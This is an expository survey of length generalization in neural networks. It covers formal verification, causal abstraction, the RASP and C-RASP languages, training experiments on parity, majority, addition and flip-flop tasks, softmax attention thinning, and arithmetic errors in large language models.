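# Proving that a trained network implements a stated algorithm on inputs longer than its training data

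## What has to be proved, and for which network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many networks take sequences as input, such as sentences, sums, computer code or strings of brackets. Every collection of examples has a longest member, so a network in use will eventually get an input longer than any in its training data. Correct behaviour on such inputs is called length generalization, and networks often fail at it. A network that is right on every string of up to fifty letters may be wrong at sixty, and its results up to fifty may show no sign of the problem.

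Two lines of research bear on whether anyone can rule this out by proof. Formal verification, an old branch of computer science, proves that programs and machines meet exact requirements. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network computes on the inside. Both need a precise claim to work on. Write M for the network with its weights fixed, and A for the specification, the exact statement of the function or algorithm that M should compute. The claim is then:

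> for every length n and every input x of length n, M(x) = A(x)

A proof of this for a given network is an all-length certificate.

The formula assumes that someone can write A down. Nobody can do this for a classifier of animal pictures, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Most of the work therefore uses formal languages, which are sets of strings over a finite alphabet. The task is to decide whether a given string belongs to the set. PARITY is the set of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's, and MAJORITY is the set with more a's than b's. The exact wording matters even for these languages. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, use a version of MAJORITY that accepts ties, so it includes the string "ab", which the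 definition above excludes.

### Testing and induction

No finite set of tests establishes the formula. If the longest string tested has N letters, perfect results fit A just as well as they fit some other function that first differs from A at length N + 1. That function need not be contrived. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses PARITY_k, the strings in PARITY that have at most k a's. PARITY and PARITY_50 agree on every string of up to 51 letters, about 4.5 quadrillion strings, and first disagree on a run of 52 a's.

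Testing can sometimes prove that M matches A if the tester knows something more about M. Suppose M and A both correspond to programs of at most a certain size. Then there is a length such that any two programs of that size that compute different functions must give different outputs on some input up to that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, call it the length complexity. If the tester can compute an upper bound on it, testing every input up to that bound amounts to a proof. The paper also shows that no such bound is computable for C-RASP, a programming language discussed below. Even where a bound is computable, the tester must know the size of the program that M corresponds to, which training does not supply.

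Induction covers infinitely many lengths with two finite arguments, a base case and an inductive step. It most naturally suits machines that read a string one letter at a time. The simplest is the finite automaton, which has finitely many states. It starts in one state, moves to a next state that depends only on the current state and the next letter, and accepts the string if it finishes in one of a designated set of states. PARITY needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

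A recurrent network works the same way, except that its state is a vector of real numbers. From the old state h and the vector x for the next letter, it computes the new state

> h′ = f(W·h + U·x + b)

where W, U and b hold trained weights and f is a fixed simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers by zero. A last layer turns the final state into an answer. Bollig treats such a network as an automaton with infinitely many states. Nothing in the definition mentions a length, so the same weights run on a string of five letters or five million.

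An inductive invariant for a machine of this kind is a property that the starting state has and that every step preserves, whatever letter the machine reads. The property therefore holds after any number of steps. If it also implies that the answer is correct, the proof is complete.

Bollig's lecture notes give a small example of a proof that covers inputs of every length. A two-state automaton with random transitions reads bits, and p is the probability that it is in its second state. Initially p = 0, and reading a bit u changes p to p/2 + u/2. The claim is that after the bits u₁, …, u_k, p equals the binary fraction 0.u_k…u₁, which has the bits in reverse order. The proof is by induction on the length of the input. The claim holds for the empty string because p = 0. It still holds after each new bit, because halving p shifts its digits one place to the right and adding u/2 puts the new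 bit in the first place after the point. For example, as the automaton reads 1, 1, 0, the value of p becomes 0.1, then 0.11, then 0.011.

Bollig also turns any automaton of this type into a recurrent network. To prove the network correct, Bollig shows that for every letter and every state vector with entries between 0 and 1, the network and the automaton move to the same next vector. Both start from the same vector, so their state vectors match after any number of letters.

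Bollig chose those weights by hand, which makes the one-step comparison easy. For a trained network, somebody has to find an invariant, and it has to describe the network's state. "The answer so far is right" is usually too weak, because a state can give the right answer now and the wrong one after the next letter. For PARITY, the invariant might be that the state lies in one region after an even number of a's and in another after an odd number, with every letter taking states in each region to the correct region.

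### Same outputs, same steps, right on average

People who say that a network "implements" an algorithm may mean any of three claims. The first, output equality, is the formula above. The second, step correspondence, is that M's internal steps match A's. The third, average accuracy, is that M is right with high probability on an input x drawn from some distribution D, or Pr[M(x) = A(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.

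Sorting shows that output equality does not imply step correspondence. Selection sort finds the smallest entry in the list and swaps it into first place, then swaps the smallest of the rest into second place, and continues this way to the end. Insertion sort goes through the list from the left and slides each new entry back to its place among those it has already handled. The two methods give identical results on any list of numbers, but their intermediate lists can differ. Starting from 3, 4, 1, 2, selection sort has 1, 4, 3, 2 after one pass, while insertion sort still has 3, 4, 1, 2. If the first entry is then overwritten with a 9, selection sort ends with 9, 2, 3, 4 because it never returns to the first place, while insertion sort ends with 1, 2, 9, 4. Input-output tests cannot distinguish the two methods, because their final results differ only when someone changes an intermediate value.

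The standard definition of step correspondence, causal abstraction, rests on exactly this kind of interference. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe network and algorithm alike as causal models: sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces some of the rules, for instance by holding one variable at 0. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if there is a translation τ of states and a translation ω of interventions such that

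> τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. One may interfere with the network and translate the outcome, or translate the interference and run the algorithm, and the result is the same. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) puts it as the network and the algorithm having the same counterfactual behaviour.

How much this demands depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues compare two small circuits that both check whether two pairs of inputs have the same relation (same or different). One circuit compares the inputs within each pair and then compares the two results. The other computes the whole answer in one internal variable and passes it on, while a second internal variable holds the comparison of the first pair and affects nothing. The circuits give the same output for every input, but flipping the first-pair comparison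 flips the output only in the first circuit. Yet a one-to-one recoding of the second circuit's states turns it into the first, if replacing whole rules counts as an intervention.

The choice also comes up with trained networks. In one that had learned this same task, a search failed to find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the space that the neurons span produced a match. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that several definitions of equivalence go by the same name. So a claim of step correspondence has no definite content unless it lists the permitted translations.

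Experiments measure average accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters, tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150, and measured the fraction of test strings for which every position was predicted correctly. A score of 100% is good evidence about strings of those lengths drawn in that way, but it doesn't cover length 151. Letting D range over all lengths doesn't help, because its probabilities must add up to one. For any ε, there is therefore a length beyond which all longer strings together have probability less than ε, and a network that fails on every one of them can still satisfy the inequality.

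If inputs and outputs correspond directly, step correspondence at every length implies output equality, which implies perfect accuracy under every distribution. Output equality does not imply step correspondence, and high accuracy under one distribution does not imply output equality. An all-length certificate needs only output equality, but the proof often reasons about the steps, as Bollig's does, because an invariant has to describe something inside the machine.

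### A transformer at every length

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer has no running state. It holds a vector for each position in the string and updates all of them in parallel, layer by layer. Information passes between positions through attention. From the vector at each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a trained matrix. The score of position j as seen from position i is the product of i's query with j's key. The softmax function converts the scores a₁, …, a_n into positive weights that sum to one,

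> weight of position j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_n))

and the head returns the average of the values under these weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, a mask restricts every position to itself and earlier ones.

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score. For the scores 3, 7, 4, 7, softmax gives weights of roughly 0.009, 0.484, 0.024 and 0.484. Average-hard attention, in the terms of *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), splits the weight equally between the two 7s, and leftmost hard attention gives it all to the first. Softmax never gives a position zero weight, so the share given to a single important position can shrink as the string grows. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, pointed out that nobody knew whether softmax transformers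 could simulate average-hard ones, or the reverse, so a theorem about one kind may not hold for the other.

The attention formula works for any n, but its weighted average mostly does not depend on the order of the letters. The usual remedy is to add a position vector p_i to the vector of the i-th letter. If training produced a table p₁, …, p_N, then position N + 1 has no entry, so M(x) is undefined for longer strings and the all-length formula is meaningless.

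One solution is to omit position vectors, and another is to compute p_i from a formula that works for every i. Huang and colleagues instead let the network grow. They observe that a single fixed-precision network with a table of position vectors generally cannot serve all lengths, because a vector of bounded size can distinguish only a limited number of positions. They prove, for a certain class of tasks, that for every N there is a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length N. These transformers all have the same precision and a bounded number of layers and heads, but their width grows in proportion to N. "The network at every length" here means an infinite family, which they analyze using a single limiting object, the Limit Transformer, that nobody trains or runs.

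They list other ways their model departs from real transformers: it uses exact arithmetic for the internal vectors, rounds attention scores to a fixed number of binary places, additionally scales those scores by the logarithm of the length, and has no normalization layers. Every claim about all input lengths needs a list like this, because a physical computer has finite memory and rounds its numbers. Even Bollig's bit-reversing automaton needs k binary digits to store p after k bits, so a machine that keeps 24 digits can't store p exactly after the 25th bit.

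### RASP, C-RASP and the MAJORITY program

A specification is easier to compare with a transformer if it uses operations that a transformer has. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language built for this purpose. On an input of length n, RASP programs handle only sequences of length n and n-by-n tables. The *select* operation fills a table by testing each pair of positions, much as attention computes a score for each pair. *Aggregate* combines the values at the positions selected in each row, and *selector_width* counts those positions. For example, a program can find how often each letter of "hello" occurs by selecting the pairs of positions with equal letters and taking the widths, which are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1.

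RASP allows more than a real transformer can do. Yang and Chiang name three assumptions behind it: average-hard attention, selection by arbitrary tests where a transformer has only products of queries and keys, and feed-forward layers that can compute any function. Their variant, C-RASP, makes none of these assumptions. A C-RASP program is a list of operations, each with a value at every position i. Operations with true-or-false values check whether the letter at i is an a, written Q_a(i), apply "not" or "and", or compare two counts. Operations with whole-number values give a constant, a sum, a difference, a choice between two counts, or the number of positions up to i where some condition P holds, written #[j ≤ i] P(j). *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) stresses that counting is the only way to move information between positions. The program accepts a string if its last operation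 is true at the last position.

MAJORITY takes three lines:

```
C_a(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_a(j)      number of a's so far
C_b(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_b(j)      number of b's so far
Maj(i) := C_b(i) < C_a(i)      more a's than b's so far
```

On the string "abbaa" it runs as follows. The two columns of fractions show how a transformer stores the counts.

| i | Letter | C_a(i) | C_b(i) | C_a(i)/(i+1) | C_b(i)/(i+1) | Maj(i) |
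|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | true |
| 2 | b | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | false |
| 3 | b | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/4 | false |
| 4 | a | 2 | 2 | 2/5 | 2/5 | false |
| 5 | a | 3 | 2 | 3/6 | 2/6 | true |

The last entry is true, so the program accepts. Each count is its previous value plus 0 or 1. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to rewrite C-RASP programs as step-by-step equations. A tool can then try to prove that a property holds at every position. The proof can use inductive invariants, although the transformer itself works in parallel.

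The fractions arise because attention computes averages rather than sums. A head that scores every position equally averages over the i letters and one start symbol, so it divides each count by i + 1. Both counts have the same divisor, so comparing the fractions gives the same answer as comparing the counts. Yang and Chiang use this method to compile every C-RASP program into a softmax transformer that has no position vectors and no limit on input length.

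That theorem requires enough numerical precision. Suppose a device rounds the two fractions to ten binary places (multiples of 1/1024). On a string with 1,025 a's and 1,024 b's, the fractions are exactly 1/2 and a little under 0.4996. Both round to 1/2, so the device treats them as tied and wrongly rejects the string.

A cleverer construction would not fix this. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that transformers recognize exactly the C-RASP languages, including MAJORITY, if precision inside attention may grow with the logarithm of the length and precision elsewhere is fixed. Transformers with fixed precision throughout recognize exactly the languages in a fragment, C-RASP₊, which cannot subtract one count from another. A finite automaton can recognize any language in that fragment, but none can recognize MAJORITY. Among the s + 1 strings of 0, 1, …, s a's, two must leave an automaton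 with s states in the same state. If these have p and q a's, with p > q, appending q b's to both gives one string with a majority of a's and one with a tie. The automaton must accept both or reject both, so it does not recognize MAJORITY.

So the three-line program correctly describes some transformer at every length under one arithmetic, but none under the other, which is the one the device uses. A correctness claim for the device must therefore state a maximum length. If the rounding of the two fractions is the only source of error, ten binary places are enough for every string of up to 2,046 letters.

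## Training experiments on inputs longer than the training data

The three-line program for MAJORITY proves that a correct transformer exists, given enough precision, but training may produce a different one. To test this, researchers train networks on short strings and count their errors on longer ones. The tasks have exact answers, so a single error refutes the claim that M(x) = A(x) at every length.

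### Addition, parity and a one-bit memory

In an early test on addition, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained T5, a pretrained transformer, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?". Accuracy depended heavily on the number format. After 1,000 examples in ordinary decimal notation, a model with 220 million parameters got no sums right at five digits or more. It got nearly all of them right at up to 15 digits when a marker after each digit gave its power of ten, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". But in those tests the training numbers were as long as the test numbers. The models failed on longer numbers, and neither more parameters nor more data fixed this. As Yang and colleagues point out, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones,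 yet training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) took four much larger models, versions of Google's LaMDA with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, and trained them further on two tasks. The first was PARITY on bit strings, with ones in place of a's. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits and the test strings had 3 to 40. The second task used short Python programs that assign true or false to variables, and asked for the last variable's value. The training lengths were 3 to 8 and the test lengths went up to 19. All four models were near perfect at the training lengths but got rapidly worse beyond them, and size made little difference.

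Their results also show that copies of one model, trained on the same data to about the same loss, could perform very differently on longer strings even when they differed only in learning rate or batch size. Choosing between these copies by their training-length scores would be almost random.

The type of network matters more. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory that a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton, deterministic context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape that the machine can rewrite. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) compared how well networks handled longer inputs on tasks from each level. Plain recurrent networks could solve the regular tasks, those with a stack could also solve the deterministic context-free ones, and those with a tape could also solve context-sensitive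 ones. There were exceptions, such as binary multiplication, which the network with a tape could not solve. Transformers didn't fit the ranking, and failed on regular tasks that an automaton with a few states can do.

The smallest task of this kind is to remember one bit. A flip-flop string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and the bit after "read" must equal the one most recently stored. In *w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0*, the last bit has to be 0. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read", then tested them on strings with 98% "ignore" and 1% "write". The test strings were the same length, but reads were typically farther from the writes they depended on. Late in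 a string, the chance that none of the preceding 100 instructions is a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, in training and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, in testing.

A one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, made no errors in any of 100 training runs. The transformers, trained on 20 times as much data, appeared perfect on fresh strings of the training type and were mostly right on the sparse ones. Their scattered errors varied from run to run and even between stages of one run. They also made errors on dense strings with only 10% "ignore", where the relevant write is usually close by. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, position vectors and kinds of regularization. Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data worked far better than any other remedy, but even then only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors.

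Rare errors make it hard to certify a network by testing. If a network errs on one string in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random strings will find no errors about 90% of the time.

### Positions and distances that training never reached

Some failures on longer inputs occur because the network uses position vectors that were never trained. Suppose a transformer has a table of 150 position vectors, and every training string starts at position 1 and has at most 50 letters. The loss never depends on vectors 51 to 150, so training leaves them at roughly their random starting values. On a longer string, the network adds vector 51 to the embedding of the 51st letter and multiplies the sum by its trained query and key matrices. The resulting attention scores are partly noise, so the head may attend to the wrong position.

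The usual fix is to start each training string at a random place in the table of position vectors, so that every vector gets some training. Huang and colleagues do this, as do Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, who also pack several examples into one context. But two letters of the same 50-letter string are still never more than 49 places apart. The attention score between positions i and j contains a product of p_i and p_j, and such a string doesn't test that product for more distant pairs. Huang and colleagues' theory includes an explicit penalty that keeps these products small. Ordinary training has no such penalty, though Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialization has a similar effect in wide networks.

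LaMDA adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance between the two positions, instead of using a table of positions, so the numbers for long distances can also go untrained. Anil and colleagues tested whether this explained the models' failures, using models that write out intermediate steps before the answer. They padded the strings with dummy symbols so that the bit the model needed was always at a distance it had seen in training. The models improved but still had serious trouble with longer strings.

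Position schemes can make a large difference to length generalization. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained transformers on parity with written-out steps, at lengths 10 to 40, using Predictive Position Coupling, in which the model also predicts position labels. Replacing this scheme with randomly shifted position vectors made length generalization much worse. So did replacing it with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, even with a training method meant to extend rotary encoding's range.

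### Shortcuts that fit only short inputs

A network can learn the wrong rule even when all its positions are well trained. To separate this problem from that of untrained positions, Anil and colleagues fixed the length of their parity strings at 30 bits, so that every position was used in training, and varied only the number of ones. They trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested them on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it.

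Their explanation is that the model counts the 1s in parallel and then turns the count into an answer. For example, an attention head could average over the string and return c/30, where c is the number of 1s. Later layers must then output "even" at 10/30, "odd" at 11/30, "even" at 12/30 and so on up to 20/30. A curve that changes direction often enough can pass through all eleven points, but training doesn't determine its value at 21/30. The sequential method flips the answer each time it reads a 1, and short strings exercise that rule as fully as long ones.

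A parallel method can be exact at every length, as the MAJORITY program is. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proved that a transformer can reproduce T steps of a finite automaton with far fewer than T layers, in some cases with a number of layers that does not depend on T, and found that ordinary training produces such parallel solutions. The risk of failure on longer inputs comes from rules that need more parts as the string grows, as the zigzag curve does.

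One remedy is to use more computation on harder problems. The network in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) does this by applying the same layers more times. It generalized to longer inputs better than the baseline methods on tasks that included parity, copying and addition.

### Attention that thins out

Suppose that an attention head has to pick one position out of n. The right position has a score g higher than the others, which all have equal scores. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so the scores can be g once and 0 for each of the n − 1 distractors. Since e⁰ = 1,

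> weight of the right position = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

For g = 10, e^g is about 22,026, so the right position gets a weight of 0.96 at n = 1,000 but only 0.18 at n = 100,000. Each distractor still gets far less weight than the right position, but together they get 0.82. Keeping the right position's weight at one half would require g = ln(n − 1), which grows with the input length, but the parameters that produce g are fixed after training.

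Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, watched this happen in a network with a single attention head. Its task was to find the largest item in a set and report a feature of it. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
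| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

They also proved that thinning is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. Let all scores lie between two constants m and M, whatever the length, and write δ for M − m. The numerator of any softmax weight is then at most e^M and the denominator at least n·e^m, so no weight can exceed e^δ/n. This goes to zero as n grows. (If the head first divides its scores by a temperature θ, then δ/θ replaces δ.)

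The last step is to show that a real transformer's scores have such bounds. The theorem assumes that the input vectors come from a finite set, that the feed-forward layers are continuous functions, that attention uses softmax with a temperature above zero, and that heads attend to all the items. A finite set of vectors fits inside a closed and bounded region. Continuous functions map such regions to closed and bounded regions, and attention only takes averages, which stay in the region spanned by the values. The vectors therefore remain bounded at every layer, and so do the scores.

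The theorem describes the limit as inputs grow longer, and the length at which the effect starts to matter varies enormously. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model. A head with that gap can give a token at most e^5.69/4,000, or about 7%, of the weight. The largest gap in the bigger model was 32.74, and for a head with that gap the bound drops below 100% only beyond about 165 trillion tokens. Thinning is also harmless where a head needs to average, as in the MAJORITY program. It hurts tasks whose answer depends on a fixed number of items, such as finding a maximum.

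The remedies all try to keep attention sharp. One is to multiply the scores by ln n, as Huang and colleagues do in their theory. The term e^g then becomes n^g, and the right position gets

> n^g / (n^g + n − 1)

which tends to one if g is greater than 1. With g = 2 the weight is 0.999 at n = 1,000 and even closer to one at n = 100,000. With g below 1 it still goes to zero, at least in exact arithmetic. Rounding changes this, as Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work out for one-layer models. If the machine sets every term below 2^(−p) to zero, and γ is the smallest difference between unequal scores, then only the top-scoring positions survive once n reaches 2^(p/γ). From that length on, softmax behaves exactly like average-hard attention. So a one-layer network of this kind may follow one rule on short strings and another on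 long ones, and tests below the switch say little about the second rule.

Veličković and colleagues proposed lowering the temperature whenever the attention weights look too spread out. This raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The gains are statistically significant but small, and the researchers call their method ad hoc.

Hard attention avoids thinning, but large transformers tend to train badly with it. Switching a trained network to hard attention is also risky because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and the right item then loses the weight softmax would have given it. Liu and colleagues found a version of this problem when they penalized spread-out attention during training. The penalty cut flip-flop errors by about a factor of ten, but some of the sharpened heads then concentrated their attention on the wrong write. In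 some cases, the head attended to the correct position early in the string and to wrong positions later.

### Predicting which tasks will generalize

By 2023 the record was a muddle of successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues proposed a rule that fits most of it. They defined RASP-L, a version of RASP restricted to operations that they expected a transformer to learn easily. Its programs have no loops and handle only small whole numbers. They may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but other arithmetic on positions, such as halving, is off limits. The conjecture is that a transformer which has learned its training data almost perfectly will probably generalize in length if

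- a single transformer can do the task at every length,
- a short RASP-L program can do it too, and
- the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that is right on them and wrong elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues propose predicting a trained model's behaviour by supposing that training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. They don't claim that the trained weights resemble those of a compiled program.

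They tested seven tasks on small transformers that they trained from scratch:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training strings | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from a to b | yes | 50 | 100 | nearly perfect |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | 10 | 60 | median accuracy 50% |
| Copy, no symbol repeated | yes | 40 | 50 | perfect |
| Sort | yes | 35 | 50 | strong |
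| Copy, only two symbols | no | several lengths | 50 | failure |
| Addition | no | several lengths | 5 or more above training | no better than chance |
| Parity | no | several lengths | 5 or more above training | no better than chance |

The two copying tasks show the effect of the restriction on positions. If no symbol repeats, the network can find its last output symbol in the original string and write the symbol that follows it. With only two symbols, that search returns many matches, so the network has to determine its exact position in the string. The third condition also matters, since the counting task did not generalize at all when every training string had the same length.

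Zhou and colleagues found better evidence for the conjecture by rewriting tasks. In ordinary addition, the model writes the leading digit first, but that digit may depend on a carry from the far end. They reversed the answer's digits and added letters to mark which digits belong together, which makes a short program possible. When the training sums had more than 40 digits, most runs added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With the same marks but the usual digit order, the models failed on these long carries until the researchers balanced the training data so that carries of all lengths were common. For parity, they had the model write a running "even" or "odd" after each 1, and most runs were perfect at 50 bits after training on more than 35. For finding the most frequent symbol, writing out the steps requires a longer program, and it made the results worse,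 as the conjecture predicts.

The result held in most runs, but not all. Runs with the same task and data came out differently even though the same short program solves the task, so the existence of that program doesn't prove that a particular network implements it. Zhou and colleagues neither expected nor saw perfect results at arbitrary lengths, and they attribute the imperfections to noisy optimization and finite precision, among other things.

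The conjecture had no proof, and RASP-L was not defined exactly enough to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues gave an exactly defined version of the conjecture and proved it for an idealized kind of training. For each n, this training selects from the transformers that have room for n positions and are correct on every string up to length n/2. It selects one whose complexity is almost as small as possible, where complexity counts layers, heads, precision, the size of the matrices and the attention between distant positions. The theorem says that if a Limit Transformer can do a task using positions only through patterns that repeat at a fixed interval and through fixed short distances, then there is a threshold N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the selected transformer is correct up to length n.

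The proof works by eliminating wrong algorithms. The cap on complexity leaves finitely many underlying algorithms, even though the transformers change with n. Each wrong algorithm makes an error on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include an error from every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. The proof does not give a value for N₀. It also assumes that the learner is trained on every string of length up to n/2 and finds a near-minimal solution, and neither assumption holds in ordinary training.

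Every C-RASP program satisfies the condition, including programs with those two uses of position. To show that other tasks do not, Huang and colleagues split a string of 2N letters into two halves, giving Alice the first and Bob the second. If a restricted Limit Transformer can do the task, Alice can send Bob a message of O(log N) bits that lets him compute everything the transformer does on his half. But Bob needs N bits to check whether two arbitrary halves are identical, even with a two-letter alphabet. The same argument rules out copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that a transformer may still do such a task up to any given length, but that longer strings then require a larger model or larger weights. If training is biased toward simple solutions, it will tend to settle on one that works only for short strings.

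Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using strings of up to 150 letters. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 languages and failed to do so on the other four. One of those four is the set of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is a b. This is essentially the flip-flop language, and an automaton needs only two states to recognize it. Another language, the strings of a's of even length, has a C-RASP program only if positions may be used.

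This is a good record for a theory of tasks, but the experimental design somewhat favours success. For each task, the researchers tried model settings from simple to complex until one did well at lengths up to 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 provide an independent test. Later work supports the approach. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as a central tool in the field and reports that transformers tend to fail on longer strings when a task falls outside it.

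### Longer training strings and the limits of random tests

The theory did not determine how long the training strings should be. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give a bound on that length and test how best to use a fixed amount of training data. They used three kinds of task: detecting at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, detecting whether all k letters of an alphabet have occurred, and listing which letters have so far followed the current one. They trained small transformers on N random strings of K letters each, ten times per setting, and kept only networks with perfect training accuracy. They tested each network on 2,000 strings, which were five times as long as the training strings in the main comparison.

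Many of those networks still failed on longer strings. For a given total of N·K letters, fewer, longer strings typically gave the best results. The same held when the researchers fixed the number of positions where the network received a correct answer to learn from. The size of the trained network had relatively little effect.

The alphabet task shows why. With 15 letters, only about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain every letter. A training set of such strings will almost never include a "yes" example, and a network that always answers "no" will then fit it perfectly. At length 62, about 80% of random strings contain every letter. This effect may also partly explain why Nogueira's models generalized from 30 digits to 60 but not from 15 to 20.

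By the same arithmetic, random tests rarely include the hard cases. At five times 62, or 310 letters, fewer than one in a hundred million random strings lack a letter. A network could answer correctly up to the 300th letter and "yes" at every position after that, whatever the string contains. It would be wrong on a string of 310 a's, but it would almost certainly get full marks on 2,000 random strings. The sparse flip-flop tests are better in this respect because they are designed to make hard cases common.

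A failure is much easier to interpret than a success. A single wrong answer proves that this network does not compute A at every length, and any weaker claim about the network must exclude the string it got wrong. It doesn't prove that the architecture can't compute A, since another training run on the same data may succeed.

Success on longer inputs never proves that a network implements the algorithm at every length, as PARITY and PARITY_50 illustrate. Thinning attention can also cause a failure that appears only beyond the tested lengths. For the attention head with a score gap of 10, suppose that the later layers give the right answer only while the right position has more than half the weight. That weight is 0.96 at 1,000 letters and 0.69 at 10,000, so the network passes at both lengths. From 22,028 letters on, the weight is below half and the network is wrong every time.

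## What is observed in large language models

Few people outside the companies that train large language models know the length of the longest sum or puzzle in the training data, so a test can seldom establish that a model works on inputs longer than any it was trained on. Researchers instead measure how accuracy changes as a task gets longer. The results depend heavily on whether the model must answer immediately, can write out intermediate steps first (chain of thought), or can use tools such as a Python interpreter.

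### Arithmetic without tools

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, prompted GPT-5.2 to give only the answer to every instance of a task, in order of size, until it made an error. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. On parity, it was right for every string of up to four bits but wrong on 11000. Because Sato tested every input in these error-free ranges, the results amount to a proof for a finite set of inputs, but only for one exact prompt and a fixed way of choosing each output token. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the error-free range for multiplication ended anywhere from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the question.

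In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that did not run code, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one, the model shifts a number by a few places before adding. In the other, it gets a carry wrong where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10, the boundary for carrying.

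GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so accuracy did not fall steadily with length. This is probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, and other lengths leave a short group at the end. A good score at 60 digits is therefore weak evidence of a good score at 59.

Newer models do better at multiplication on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025). In May 2025, no model got 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 right. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved it in all five attempts, along with six easier products. But seven fixed problems are weak evidence of whether these models can multiply other nine-digit numbers.

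### How models add short numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of models, mainly from the Llama family, during arithmetic in which each operand and the answer fit into a single token of at most three digits. They found that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, favours the answers "5", "005" and "05", and its label includes results from 4 to 6. The individual rules are unreliable, but the correct answer usually gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found nothing like long addition.

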